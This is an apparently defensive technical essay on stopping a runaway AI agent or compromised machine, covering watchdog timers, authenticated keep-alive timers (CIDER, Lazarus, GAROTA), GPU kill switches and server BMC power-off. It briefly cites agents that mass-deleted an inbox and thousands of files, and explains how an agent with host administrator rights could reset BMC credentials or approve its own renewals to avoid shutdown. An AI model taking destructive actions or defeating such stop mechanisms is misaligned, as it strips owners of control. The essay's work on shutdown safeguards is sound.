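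In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal 2007 crash involving a 2005 Toyota Camry. The plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the engine's air valve opens. Toyota's lawyer suggested that the driver had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake.

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for his testimony as the plaintiffs' expert, describes what he found during about 18 months of access to Toyota's source code. The main processor ran 24 tasks, or routines that take turns running. One, which Barr called Task X, calculated the throttle angle and held the main fail-safes. According to Barr, a timer interrupt restarted the watchdog, which could not detect when most tasks had died.

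Barr listed what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog reset the processor in one case. Fifteen task deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In the other eight cases the engine stalled or cut out, sometimes only after the driver moved a pedal. In one test with a dead task, the car accelerated from a set speed of 68 miles an hour to more than 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

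NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), an earlier government-commissioned study of the throttle system, gives a different account of the watchdog, in which the lowest-priority task restarted the count. Such a task runs only when the others leave it time, so this design can detect an overloaded processor. It is poor at detecting a dead task, because a task that dies reduces the load, as Koopman (2014) pointed out in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*. Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, agreed with Barr that a timer routine restarted the watchdog, but he had not seen the source code, so his agreement adds little evidence.

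NASA's team found no software defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration, and did not consider the electronics a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. It added that failing to find proof did not mean such a fault was impossible. Ray LaHood, then the US transportation secretary, went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Barr and Koopman replied that NASA had worked from incomplete and partly wrong information, including a mistaken belief that the main processor's memory had error correction.

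Toyota called the system "well-designed and well-tested" in a 2011 statement that WardsAuto reported. At the trial, its expert argued that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages. When Koopman wrote in 2014, the company still disputed that the throttle system was flawed.

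The cause of the crash remained in dispute after the verdict. Barr conceded that he could not identify the defect with certainty, and argued only that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not. David Cummings, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), called the plaintiffs' theory of causation "not credible". The criticism of the watchdog applies whatever caused the crash, because on either account of how the count was restarted, the restarts could continue after a task died.

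### Agents that are busy doing harm

A watchdog detects silence, so it would not have stopped the agent in Summer Yue's inbox, which was never silent. An intruder on a compromised host can also keep restarting the timer indefinitely. An ordinary watchdog therefore helps only when a machine hangs.

Designers can narrow the gap by requiring a health check before each restart of the count. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* advises restarting the count from the program's main loop, or from an interrupt only after checking that the program's various parts have run correctly. On Linux, Weingel suggests that a program could confirm a web server still responds before restarting the count. The equivalent for an agent would be a test request to the program that runs it. This would catch an agent that had frozen while the operating system was still healthy, but probably not one like Yue's.

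Ganssle's scheme for multitasking systems comes closer to what an owner needs. Each task adds to its own counter whenever it runs. A separate watchdog task checks the counters and restarts the hardware timer only if every counter is between its minimum and maximum. A task that normally runs every 50 milliseconds should show a count of about 20 after one second. Developers find the limits by recording normal operation, perhaps for a day or a week.

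An owner could apply the maximum to an agent's actions, such as deletions, payments or outgoing messages per minute. A limit on deletions might well have stopped the agent in Yue's inbox, but it has to count deleted items rather than commands, because one command can delete thousands of items. Agents are also less regular than the tasks in an engine controller. An agent may wait minutes for a reply from its model and then make a burst of legitimate changes, so a limit loose enough to avoid false resets will let damage through. Ganssle admits that this kind of profiling fails even in ordinary devices when tasks run rarely or erratically.

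Even a perfect check before every restart of the timer would not remove the delay. If the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in 100 seconds were running on the machine, the 10-second watchdog would reset the machine 7 to 10 seconds after the deletions began, when about 3,400 to 4,800 files would already be gone. A program that detects the problem should kill the agent at once and leave the watchdog as the fallback.

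An intruder who has compromised the host can bypass any check of this kind and restart the count directly. Permission to keep running therefore has to come from somewhere the intruder does not control, which is why some designs use timers that only an outside party can extend.

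## Timers and chip locks that need outside permission

When only an outside party can extend a machine's timer, each permission signal lets the machine run for a limited time. The machine stops running if these signals, called keep-alives, stop arriving.

### The grenade timer

An early step in this direction was a timer that nobody could extend. *The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000) dealt with cheap microcontrollers, the single-chip computers in appliances and meters, that might run programs written by strangers. Most of these chips had no privileged mode, so a guest program could do anything the operating system could. One example was a prepaid electricity meter that also ran a bank's payment program. If the bank's program got stuck in a loop, or its author meant it to hog the processor, the meter could no longer cut the supply when the credit ran out. An ordinary watchdog timer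 would not help, because the guest program could restart its count.

The paper's timer can't be reloaded while it is running. Once the operating system sets and starts it, neither the operating system nor the guest can postpone the reset, though a guest that finishes early can bring it forward. When the timer reaches zero, it activates the processor's reset line and the operating system takes over again.

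The circuit needs few more gates than a plain counter, so it is cheap and hard to attack. It holds no keys and receives no messages, and a program can affect a running count only by ending it early. Stajano and Anderson compared an ordinary watchdog to a checksum, which detects accidental errors, and the grenade timer to a cryptographic hash, which also resists deliberate tampering. The timer doesn't protect memory, though, so a guest program could overwrite the operating system code that runs after the reset. They suggested keeping that code in read-only memory or having the timer restrict which memory addresses the guest can reach.

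A grenade timer set to one hour would reset a compromised host within the hour, whatever the intruder did, but it would also interrupt a healthy agent every hour. To avoid those interruptions, someone must be able to extend the count without letting the intruder do the same.

### CIDER and dominance

CIDER, a system from 2019, does this with signed messages. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, by Xu, Huber and colleagues, describes its design for large fleets of networked devices such as traffic lights and air-quality sensors. If an intruder takes over every device in a fleet, technicians may have to visit each one. CIDER instead gives the owner's server, called the hub, "dominance" over the devices, meaning that the hub can choose any code and force a device to run it within a bounded time. Dominance is stronger than attestation, in which a device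 only proves to the hub which software it is running.

The slides for their talk, Xu, Huber and colleagues' *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the IoT*, break dominance down into three guarantees:

1. After every reset, the device starts CIDER's own bootloader, unaltered. A bootloader is the program that prepares a machine and starts its main software.
2. The bootloader hands control only to software that the hub approves.
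3. The hub can force a reset within a set time, whatever the device is running.

The first guarantee depends on latches, which are hardware protections that software can switch on but only a reset can switch off. Before the bootloader hands over control, it sets a latch that blocks writes to the storage holding its own code until the next reset, when the bootloader runs again. Another latch blocks both reads and writes to the secret from which the device derives its identity. The bootloader and the main software never run at the same time, so CIDER does not rely on the hardware that separates programs running side by side, which is complicated and has a history of serious bugs.

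For the second guarantee, the bootloader calculates a fingerprint of the main software and sends it to the hub. The hub either approves that software or supplies a replacement, which the bootloader installs. To avoid a network exchange at every start, the running software can fetch in advance a signed boot ticket that is valid only for the next start.

This approval step can also keep a reset from immediately restarting the agent. A hub could refuse to approve the agent's software or send a version of the system without the agent.

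### How a ticket extends the count

The third guarantee comes from an authenticated watchdog timer, whose count only a cryptographically signed message from outside can extend. It works as follows:

1. The bootloader starts the timer with an initial timeout, such as a day, and gives it the hub's public key. Nothing on the device can then stop the timer or change these settings until the next reset.
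2. The main software asks the timer for a nonce, a random number for use only once.
3. It sends the nonce to the hub, with signed evidence of which software the device booted.
4. If the hub is satisfied, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of seconds.
5. The main software passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the nonce and the signature and adds the seconds to the count.

A public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so an intruder who has read everything on the device still can't forge a ticket. The nonce prevents the intruder from reusing old tickets. The intruder controls the software that carries the messages and can discard them, but then the count runs out.

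The evidence in step 3 identifies the software but not its behavior. OpenClaw has the same fingerprint whether it is sorting mail or deleting it. CIDER relies on an administrator to notice that something is wrong, so an agent's owner would need a separate reason to refuse a ticket, such as an alarm from a mailbox monitor on another machine. With such a timer on her Mac mini, Summer Yue could have refused the next ticket from her phone and nothing on the Mac could have overridden her refusal, though she would still have had to wait for the timer to run out.

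### The longest wait for a reset

The wait for the reset depends on L, the time that each ticket adds, and g, the grace period, which is the time left on the timer when the hub issues the next ticket. The timer holds g + L immediately after a renewal and runs down to g just before the next one, so the owner waits between g and g + L, depending on when they decide to stop the machine.

With one-hour tickets and a 10-minute grace period, the reset comes 10 to 70 minutes after the decision. One-minute tickets and a 15-second grace period shorten that to 15 to 75 seconds, during which the file-deleting coding agent, at 480 files a second, would delete another 7,200 to 36,000 files.

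The grace period is also the longest network outage that a healthy machine is sure to survive, because the link may fail just as a renewal is due. An owner who wants the machine to keep running through 10-minute outages therefore has to accept a stop that takes at least 10 minutes. Even with 30-second tickets, a machine with a 10-minute grace period takes 10 to 10.5 minutes to stop.

In CIDER, each ticket adds to whatever time is left, so the software could build up a reserve and delay the reset unless the hub refuses early requests. A boot ticket fetched before the owner's decision also lets the same software start once more after the reset and run for the initial timeout. With one-hour tickets, 10 minutes of grace and an initial timeout of a day, unwanted software could keep running for 25 hours and 10 minutes, plus the time to boot. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the extra start and suggest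 a shorter timeout to compensate. An initial timeout of 10 minutes would reduce the total to 80 minutes, plus the time to boot.

Once the maximum wait has passed without a new ticket, the owner can infer that the machine has reset, if the timer and its reset wire work. A device without a valid boot ticket then contacts the hub through CIDER's recovery program, which signs with a key that the main software never receives.

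### What CIDER cost on real boards

No microcontroller had an authenticated watchdog built in, so Xu and colleagues made one from a separate microcontroller that cost less than $3 in bulk. Two serial wires and a reset wire connected it to the main board. They estimated that a small cryptographic chip and a simpler microcontroller could do the same job for under $1. The watchdog's logic took 200 lines of code, plus 3,600 lines from a formally verified cryptographic library.

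They tested CIDER on three boards, with these results:

| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $240 | $35, plus $120 for a connector board | $15 |
| Start-up without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start-up with a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Start-up without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.5 s |
| Start-up with a small software update | 15.6 s | 20.8 s | 30.2 s |
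| Slowdown when fetching a ticket every minute | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |

On the first two boards, the slowdown was smaller than the variation between benchmark programs. Fetching a ticket took about 0.64 seconds on average, and the boards behaved normally in short tests with a new ticket every 15 seconds. Frequent renewal therefore slows the machine very little, and in practice network reliability limits how short a ticket's lifetime can be.

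The latches took more work. On the Raspberry Pi module, the board's reset signal did not reach the storage chip, so the write protection stayed on after a reset, and the team had to solder on a wire. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, which would have removed the protection too early, so the team added a lock with a secret number. Anyone building a similar system should check that a single reset reaches every relevant part and that none of those parts can be reset separately.

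CIDER assumes that the hub is secure and that the intruder works remotely and can't block the network forever. Xu and colleagues cite a Symantec finding that fewer than 1% of network-layer flooding attacks during a single quarter of 2015 lasted more than a day. For devices that have to work while the hub is unreachable, they propose a safe mode, a protected minimal program that runs with the network off. An elevator could then keep carrying passengers without remote diagnostics. An agent's host could also start without the agent, so the owner could still use the files on it.

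### Lazarus: the timer inside the main chip

A $3 timer is expensive on a device whose main chip costs about the same. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) moved the timer into the device's own microcontroller. Secure-world code in Arm's TrustZone controls an ordinary watchdog and restarts it only while the hub's tickets allow.

Hardware watchdogs typically run for a few minutes at most, but a ticket may need to last for hours. Lazarus therefore chains short countdowns, so that ten one-minute rounds make a 10-minute timeout. Shortly before each countdown expires, the watchdog raises an interrupt, and the secure-world handler reduces a counter by one and restarts the countdown if any rounds remain.

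An intruder might also try to disable the device or its timer. On the prototype's chip, some sleep states stop the clock that drives the watchdog, so Lazarus blocks them. It also limits writes to flash memory because too many wear it out. To enforce these rules, it makes the normal world ask the secure world for access to the power controls and storage. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time, and fetching one every hour used 0.01%. Startup with a valid boot ticket took about 1.4 seconds.

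Lazarus needs less hardware than CIDER, but its timer is less independent of the machine it has to stop. CIDER's external timer connects to that machine through three wires, while Lazarus's timer is on the same chip. Huber and colleagues assume that Lazarus's core code has no exploitable flaw and that the chip successfully isolates that code.

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) re-examined both systems in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* and concluded that neither delivers the unconditional recovery it promises. They found that an attacker can easily make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and that an attack on a weakness in the trusted code could make a device unavailable and prevent its recovery. For someone who mainly wants to stop an agent, the ticket problem is less worrying because a machine without valid tickets resets. The attack on the trusted code is worse because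 it removes the owner's means of regaining control. It breaks an assumption that the original designers stated but that an owner can do little to check.

Their repair adds two start-up modes on the same hardware as Lazarus. LZ_VERIFY tries to determine whether a disruption comes from the network or from an attack on the device, and MIN_APP keeps a minimal service running during an attack. Under network attack, availability rose from 1.66% with Lazarus to 99.95% with the repair. The higher figure includes time in MIN_APP, when devices were not running their full software.

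### GAROTA: guaranteed execution on very small chips

CIDER and Lazarus force a reset when a timer expires. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) extends the idea to other events, including a button press, a sensor reading and a network message. It is designed for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, which are too small for TrustZone.

Each of these events raises an interrupt. GAROTA adds a small circuit that monitors the processor's signals and resets the chip if untrusted code tries to mask that interrupt or change its handler. It guarantees that whenever the chosen event occurs, the processor will eventually run the trusted code from its first instruction. It also guarantees that if anything interferes with that code while it runs, the chip will reset and run it again before any other program.

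The circuit added 42 lookup tables and 33 registers to the test processor, increases of 2.3% and 4.8%. Aliaj and colleagues checked by computer that the circuit has the required properties and that these properties imply the two guarantees. The proof does not cover mistakes in the trusted code, and the phrase "at some point" sets no deadline. Aliaj and colleagues also excluded physical attacks and jamming, so the guarantee for a network command begins only when the command reaches the chip.

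One of their demonstrations resets the chip when a message beginning with the letter "r" arrives, even if malware controls everything else on it. For simplicity, the demonstration doesn't check who sent the message, but they say a real system needs to. A chip this small is impractical for running an AI agent, but it could serve as the external timer for a machine that runs one.

### Locks inside AI accelerators

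Accelerators are the processors, mostly GPUs, that run large AI models. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building a keep-alive into them by scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as a switch that routes data, and keeps its own usage allowance:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
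2. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner forwards to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that nonce, and the block checks it and increases the allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops performing its function.

The blocks count down operations instead of seconds, so a licence limits how much work the chip does. The same licence could last longer on a lightly used chip.

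The redundancy is meant to resist people with physical access to the chip. To use the chip without a license, they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. He also suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that breaking one algorithm does not unlock the chip.

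Petrie's main concern is stolen or diverted chips. The authoriser might be a regulator or a group of countries. The lock is only a design, and Petrie expects that building it into chips would take years. He also concedes that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, April 2026), proposes the opposite approach, a module that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted monitor sends it a 64-byte message. The module authenticates the message with a stored secret key and uses a counter to reject repeated messages. This takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at 1 gigahertz. The module would occupy less than a millionth of the GPU's area.

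Forzani tested the module in hardware description code, which specifies a circuit before anyone makes it, for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Nobody has yet shown that it works in a manufactured chip. The module looks for the message among data written to the GPU's memory. If the message gets there through the host's software, the path is in-band even though the actuator is hardware. The module also differs from Petrie's main design in storing a secret key. Petrie's design keeps only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret there to steal.

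An accelerator lock also stops only part of a locally hosted agent. If the model runs on the locked chip, the agent can't choose new actions, but a deletion command already running on the main processor continues. If the agent calls a model in a distant data centre, locking the local GPU may not affect the agent at all.

### Keep-alive against kill signal

The choice between a keep-alive and a kill signal depends mostly on what should happen when communication fails. Petrie chose a keep-alive because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection. An intruder on a local host can create much the same problem by discarding incoming messages. A kill signal is faster when it gets through, and it does not risk shutting down a healthy machine whenever the network fails.

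| Event | Keep-alive | Kill signal |
|---|---|---|
| The owner orders a stop and the link works | The machine stops when its remaining time runs out | The machine stops as soon as it has checked the message |
| Someone jams the link | The machine still stops when its time runs out | The machine keeps running |
| The network fails by accident | A healthy machine stops if the outage outlasts its remaining time | A healthy machine keeps running, but the owner can't stop it until the link returns |
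| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can keep a machine running against the owner's wishes | The thief can stop healthy machines |
| The owner loses every copy of the key | All the machines eventually stop and can't get permission to run | The machines keep running and can't be stopped this way |

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken link or use a storage device to carry licences to the chips. That may suit a data centre under an international agreement, but it is far too slow to stop a runaway agent. He proposes guarding against key theft by requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and by using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups in several places guard against loss of the keys, though each backup must also be protected.

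An owner could also combine the two methods, sending a kill signal for speed and withholding the next ticket in case the signal does not arrive. A machine with one-minute tickets and 15 seconds of grace would then usually stop almost at once, or within 75 seconds if an intruder blocked the signal. Long outages would still stop healthy machines.

### The dispute over chip kill switches

A lock that obeys an outside party gives that party, and anyone who breaks into its systems, power over the machine. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made this argument in a company post in August 2025. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in NVIDIA's chips. The company therefore had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, although that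 does not make the argument wrong.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that the government access itself undermined users' confidence.

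These are two objections, one about consent and one about security, and owner-held keys answer the first. NVIDIA accepts remote wiping of a phone because it is an optional software feature that the user controls, but objects to a hardwired switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". If the owner of a machine chooses the lock and holds its only key, the seller cannot operate it. CIDER can also install a new hub key when a device changes hands, so a buyer does not have to depend on the seller's hub.

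The security objection is harder to answer. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure within the chip, but a stolen signing key would still unlock every block that accepts it. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but not impossible. A break-in at a CIDER hub would be worse, because the hub controls what its devices run as well as whether they run. An owner who only wants to stop a machine could reduce that risk by using a key that can extend the timer but can't approve new software.

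In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue that full-chip shutdown is a single point of failure and also disrupts harmless work on the same chip. They propose slowing the chip instead, mainly by restricting its fast on-chip memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one such resource to an eighth reduced performance on some AI workloads by up to 80%. With an 80% reduction, the same work takes five times as long, which gives people time to investigate. Slowing the chip would be a poor way to stop a deletion, because a slow model can still issue a short command that deletes thousands of files. The design also needs an authenticated trigger if the order to slow the chip comes from outside, so somebody still has to protect a key.

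In the United States, the argument is now tied to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replied to NVIDIA by quoting a clause that prohibits reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would also direct the government to assess whether chips need further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. Both descriptions can be true, because a law can order a study of something without requiring it. In July 2026 the bill was due to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

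The bill concerns chips that might end up in the wrong country. For an owner who wants to stop an agent at home or in the office, the more immediate risk is that the agent can reach the signing key. If the ticket server accepts a password the agent holds, a compromised agent could approve its own renewals. The key therefore belongs on a separate device, behind a login the agent has never held.

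## Server management controllers: remote power-off and its weaknesses

Most servers already contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate device with its own login that can turn the server off. It accepts power-off commands from any machine that can reach its network port. Manufacturers added it so that technicians could recover crashed servers without travelling to them, and it does that job well. It is less dependable against an agent or intruder with administrator rights on the host, because on many servers those rights extend to the BMC.

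### A second computer on the board

A BMC has its own processor, memory and flash storage, and usually its own copy of Linux and its own user accounts. It draws power from supply lines that stay live when the rest of the machine is off (Prestwich, *Out-of-Band Remote Computer Recovery Concepts and Strategies*, 2015), so it starts before the host and keeps running after the host shuts down. Only removing mains power stops it (HD Moore, *Lights Out*, talk at the Black Hat security conference, August 2026).

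Some manufacturers sell BMCs under their own names, such as HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC and Lenovo's XCC. Others use firmware from the supplier AMI or the open-source project OpenBMC. The DGX H100, a server for large AI models, also has a BMC, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

An administrator login to the BMC gives control of the host's screen, keyboard, firmware and power. It also lets the owner start the host from a disk image stored on another computer. After a stop, the owner can use such an image to examine the host's disk without starting the agent.

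The BMC may have a dedicated network port that the host's operating system can't use directly, or it may share a port with the host and send its traffic through the host's network adapter. Many boards support both arrangements, and Moore notes that a management command can switch between them. A BMC that its owner connected to a private network could therefore end up on the host's ordinary network.

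### From the owner's console to the power circuit

The older way to send a power-off command is through IPMI, the standard that also defines the BMC's watchdog timer. A command from the owner's laptop takes this route:

1. The laptop opens a session with the BMC over the network and proves that it has the password for an account.
2. It sends a Chassis Control command with the value for "power down".
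3. The BMC checks that the account has enough privilege.
4. The BMC's firmware translates the command into a forced power-off and changes the signal on a wire to the board's power circuit.
5. The power circuit turns off the host's main supply. The standby supply stays on, so the BMC keeps running.

These steps don't involve the host's operating system, and the account used for them doesn't need full administrator rights. Moore compared firmware from many manufacturers and found that 24 of 25 product lines assigned power control to the Operator level, one below Administrator. An owner can therefore create an emergency-stop account that can't change other accounts or replace the firmware. That account could usually still change which disk the host starts from, so its password needs protection too.

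An early version of OpenBMC's power-control program for Intel-based servers provides an example of the wire in step 4. The BMC had two connections that received signals from the power and reset buttons, and two that sent signals to the board. A BMC connected this way can hold the outgoing power line active for several seconds, as if someone were holding down the power button. Forcing the power off this way may take as long as pressing the button by hand, which is at least four seconds on many Intel machines.

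Intel's IPMI specification includes a command that disables the power-off and reset buttons on a chassis that allows it. Someone who controls the BMC may therefore also be able to leave a person at the server with no way to cut its power except unplugging it.

Redfish, the successor to IPMI, works over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. The owner's program logs in and sends a short text message with a reset type, such as "ForceOff", to an address on the BMC. The command then takes much the same route to the power circuit. Lenovo's *POST* lists eight reset types for one range of servers, including forced and graceful versions of both shutdown and restart.

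Support for Redfish does not guarantee a forced power-off. Huawei's *Resetting the System* lists only a graceful restart for one of the company's devices. Documentation from the hardware maker AVerMedia shows how a program can read the permitted reset types from the machine itself. An owner should check these before an emergency to avoid losing time on a command the machine doesn't support.

### Which commands need the host's cooperation

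The commands have similar names but behave very differently on a hung or compromised host. The table uses definitions from Intel's IPMI specification and from DMTF, the industry body that maintains Redfish.

| Command | IPMI name | Redfish name | Does it need the host's cooperation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful shutdown | Soft shutdown | GracefulShutdown | Yes | The operating system closes its programs and the machine turns off |
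| Forced off | Power down | ForceOff | No | The machine turns off without warning the operating system |
| Power cycle | Power cycle | PowerCycle | No | The machine turns off briefly, then starts again |
| Reset | Hard reset | ForceRestart | No | The machine restarts |
| Diagnostic interrupt | Pulse diagnostic interrupt | Nmi | Yes, because the kernel supplies the handler | The kernel typically saves diagnostic data and halts |

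Under IPMI, the BMC requests a graceful shutdown by imitating a fatal overheating signal, which a working operating system responds to by shutting down. Because this depends on the operating system, it fails in the same cases as a short press of the power button.

Only a forced power-off leaves the machine off without relying on the host. A power cycle or reset normally restarts the agent, as a watchdog reset does. If the agent is harmless but stuck, the owner can request a graceful shutdown first and force the power off if the machine is still running after, say, 30 seconds. If the agent is deleting files, the owner should force the power off at once.

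Redfish also has a "PushPowerButton" command, which simulates an ordinary press of the power button rather than forcing the machine off. DMTF warns that the result can depend on the machine's state and settings.

A separate IPMI setting controls whether a server stays off, starts up, or goes back to its previous state when mains power returns after an outage. If the owner forces off a machine that is set to always start, a brief power cut would restart the agent. An owner who wants a stop to last should set the machine to stay off.

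### Reading the power state back

A successful reply to a power command does not prove that the machine is off. Intel's specification lets a BMC reply before it carries out the action. The same can happen with Redfish. In Lenovo's example, the BMC accepts the request and returns a task marked "New". Lenovo tells the operator to wait five seconds and then read the machine's power state.

During the change, the state may read "PoweringOff", which DMTF defines as temporary. A stop script should keep checking the state until it is "Off" and raise an alarm if that takes too long. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* describes a firmware design that helps with this. The BMC tracks the host's state itself and must either deliver the requested result or log an error.

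The "Off" state can also be ambiguous, because both a forced off and a Redfish "Suspend" command end in it. A forced off erases the contents of the agent's RAM, but "Suspend" saves the machine's state to disk, so the agent and other saved programs can resume at the next start.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) reports the server's power state from outside the host, and server clusters rely on this report when they force a suspect machine off. But the report is only as reliable as the BMC's firmware. A power meter on the supply provides a separate check, though it will not read zero while the BMC is running, because the BMC also draws power.

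### Desktops, laptops and Macs

Most desktops and laptops have no BMC. Business models may have something similar in the chipset, and in 2015 Prestwich described this as a standard feature of many business-grade computers. The best-known version is Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT), part of the vPro range. It has its own firmware and processor and can turn the machine off or show its screen remotely while the operating system is down. Someone has to set it up first, and it shares the machine's network adapter with the operating system.

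AMD's business processors support DASH, a DMTF standard for managing desktops and laptops remotely. DASH also depends on the PC's network adapter and the manufacturer's firmware. A home PC may have neither AMT nor DASH.

Apple's narrower equivalent lets an organisation that manages its Macs centrally start, shut down and restart certain desktop models through another Mac on the same network. It requires enrolment and preparation, so it is of little use to someone with a single Mac mini at home.

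Many ordinary PCs support Wake-on-LAN, but it can only turn a machine on, so their owners need an external device to turn them off remotely. Some remote keyboard-and-screen units can connect to the power-button pins on a PC's motherboard, which lets the owner hold the power button down from a distance. Prestwich describes a remotely switched power supply as the basic method for machines with no management port. This method offers less control, but it works with nearly any computer that has no battery.

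These features need the same scrutiny as a BMC. A flaw in AMT, disclosed in 2017, let an attacker log in without knowing the password. AMT also has a local channel to the host, so an owner should check which settings the host's software can change.

### The host's own channel to its BMC

The host and its BMC need to communicate for ordinary maintenance. Software on the host reads temperatures and fan speeds from the BMC and restarts the BMC's watchdog timer. Administrators also use the link to set up the BMC's address and first accounts. On many servers this link is the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) interface, a channel on the server board that does not pass through the network.

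Commands sent over KCS require no password or login, whereas remote users must log in and get the privileges of their account. According to Moore, OpenBMC's standard design gives every KCS command administrator privileges. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can therefore add BMC accounts, change account passwords or replace the BMC's firmware.

The main flaw in using a BMC to stop an agent is that anyone with administrator rights on the host can reset the BMC's password or change its network address. This made sense when the people who administered a server also owned it, since they could recover from a forgotten BMC password. An agent with administrator rights can do the same without finding a software bug. It probably couldn't block a power-off command that the BMC was already carrying out, but if it had changed the password or address beforehand, the owner's command would not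 be carried out at all.

Companies that rent out whole servers face this problem because their customers have full control of the host. In a 2020 discussion, one operator complained that Supermicro's chassis could reset its servers' BMCs only over the network, which didn't work once a customer had changed a BMC's address. Kreger (2020), in *Securing physical hosts in hostile environments*, replied that the equipment was "kind of designed that way to always trust the user". As Kreger remembered it, restoring the factory settings meant moving a jumper on the board, cycling the power and then setting the password and address again from the host.

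The host can also reach the BMC through channels other than KCS. Moore describes an HPE interface that lets an administrator on the host manage the BMC without a BMC login. Two widely used generations of ASPEED BMC chips shipped with hardware links that gave the host access to all of the BMC's memory. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019. Firmware can turn the links off, but affected products continued to ship for years.

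Many servers also have an internal network link between the host and the BMC. Its traffic never leaves the chassis, so a firewall on the management network can't filter it. An owner who has isolated the BMC's external port may still have left this internal route open.

Connecting a BMC to a network so that its owner can stop an agent also gives attackers a new way into the host. NVIDIA's security researchers examined AMI BMC firmware that many data centres use, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. Once they controlled the BMC, they could get into the host's operating system without a password and turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. The firmware lacked several protections that are standard in modern operating systems.

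### Closing or filtering the channel

The most direct defence is to disable the host channel. Moore ranks this second among the measures for operators, after turning off IPMI itself, and reports that providers of rented servers do it. Kreger thought some manufacturers' equipment allowed it, so an owner should check before buying. The setting has to be in the BMC or the firmware, and the host must not be able to change it. Moore also suggests blocking the host's drivers for these channels, which is a sensible extra step, but an intruder with administrator rights could load them again.

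Disabling the channel stops monitoring programs on the host from reading the BMC's sensors, although a separate computer can still read them over the network. It also stops the host from restarting the IPMI watchdog through KCS, so an owner who relies on this should turn the watchdog off first to avoid an unwanted reset.

A less drastic option is IPMI's optional "firmware firewall", which can disable individual commands on one channel while leaving them available on another. The owner could let the host read temperatures but block it from changing accounts, network settings and firmware. The settings survive a restart. However, the host can remove the restrictions if it can still use the command that changes the filter. Intel's specification recommends that this command remain permanently available on at least one channel, which should be the owner's network connection.

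OpenBMC has a comparable filter that lets through only approved commands from the host, but Moore notes that someone has to turn it on. Lenovo's controllers let the owner lower the privilege level of the host channel.

Several manufacturers also offer a lockdown mode. Dell's version blocks most configuration changes, including many that come from the host, but power commands still work. Newer HPE controllers can require software on the host to log in. These modes help in stopping an agent because they protect the owner's access without disabling remote power-off. They differ between models and firmware versions, so the only reliable check is to log in to the host as an administrator and try a harmless change to the BMC's settings.

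With signed firmware, the BMC checks a cryptographic signature before it installs an update, so an intruder can't easily replace its software. This doesn't stop an administrator on the host from changing a password through a permitted command. Manufacturers have also made mistakes in the checks. Moore found one product that read its verification key from a file that users could overwrite, and another that calculated a checksum for a restored configuration and then ignored the result.

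### Moore's 2026 study

All these defences depend on the BMC being able to keep out people who have no password. Moore tested whether it could by scanning BMCs and related equipment, such as console servers and remotely controlled power strips, on the public internet and inside companies.

For the public scan, Moore searched the device index Shodan for 79 classes of equipment and found 170,869 addresses. The scanner tried up to 63 ports at each address, identified the product from the replies and ran only the checks that applied to that product. About 126,000 devices responded. Moore ran the same checks on 130,448 devices from corporate inventories.

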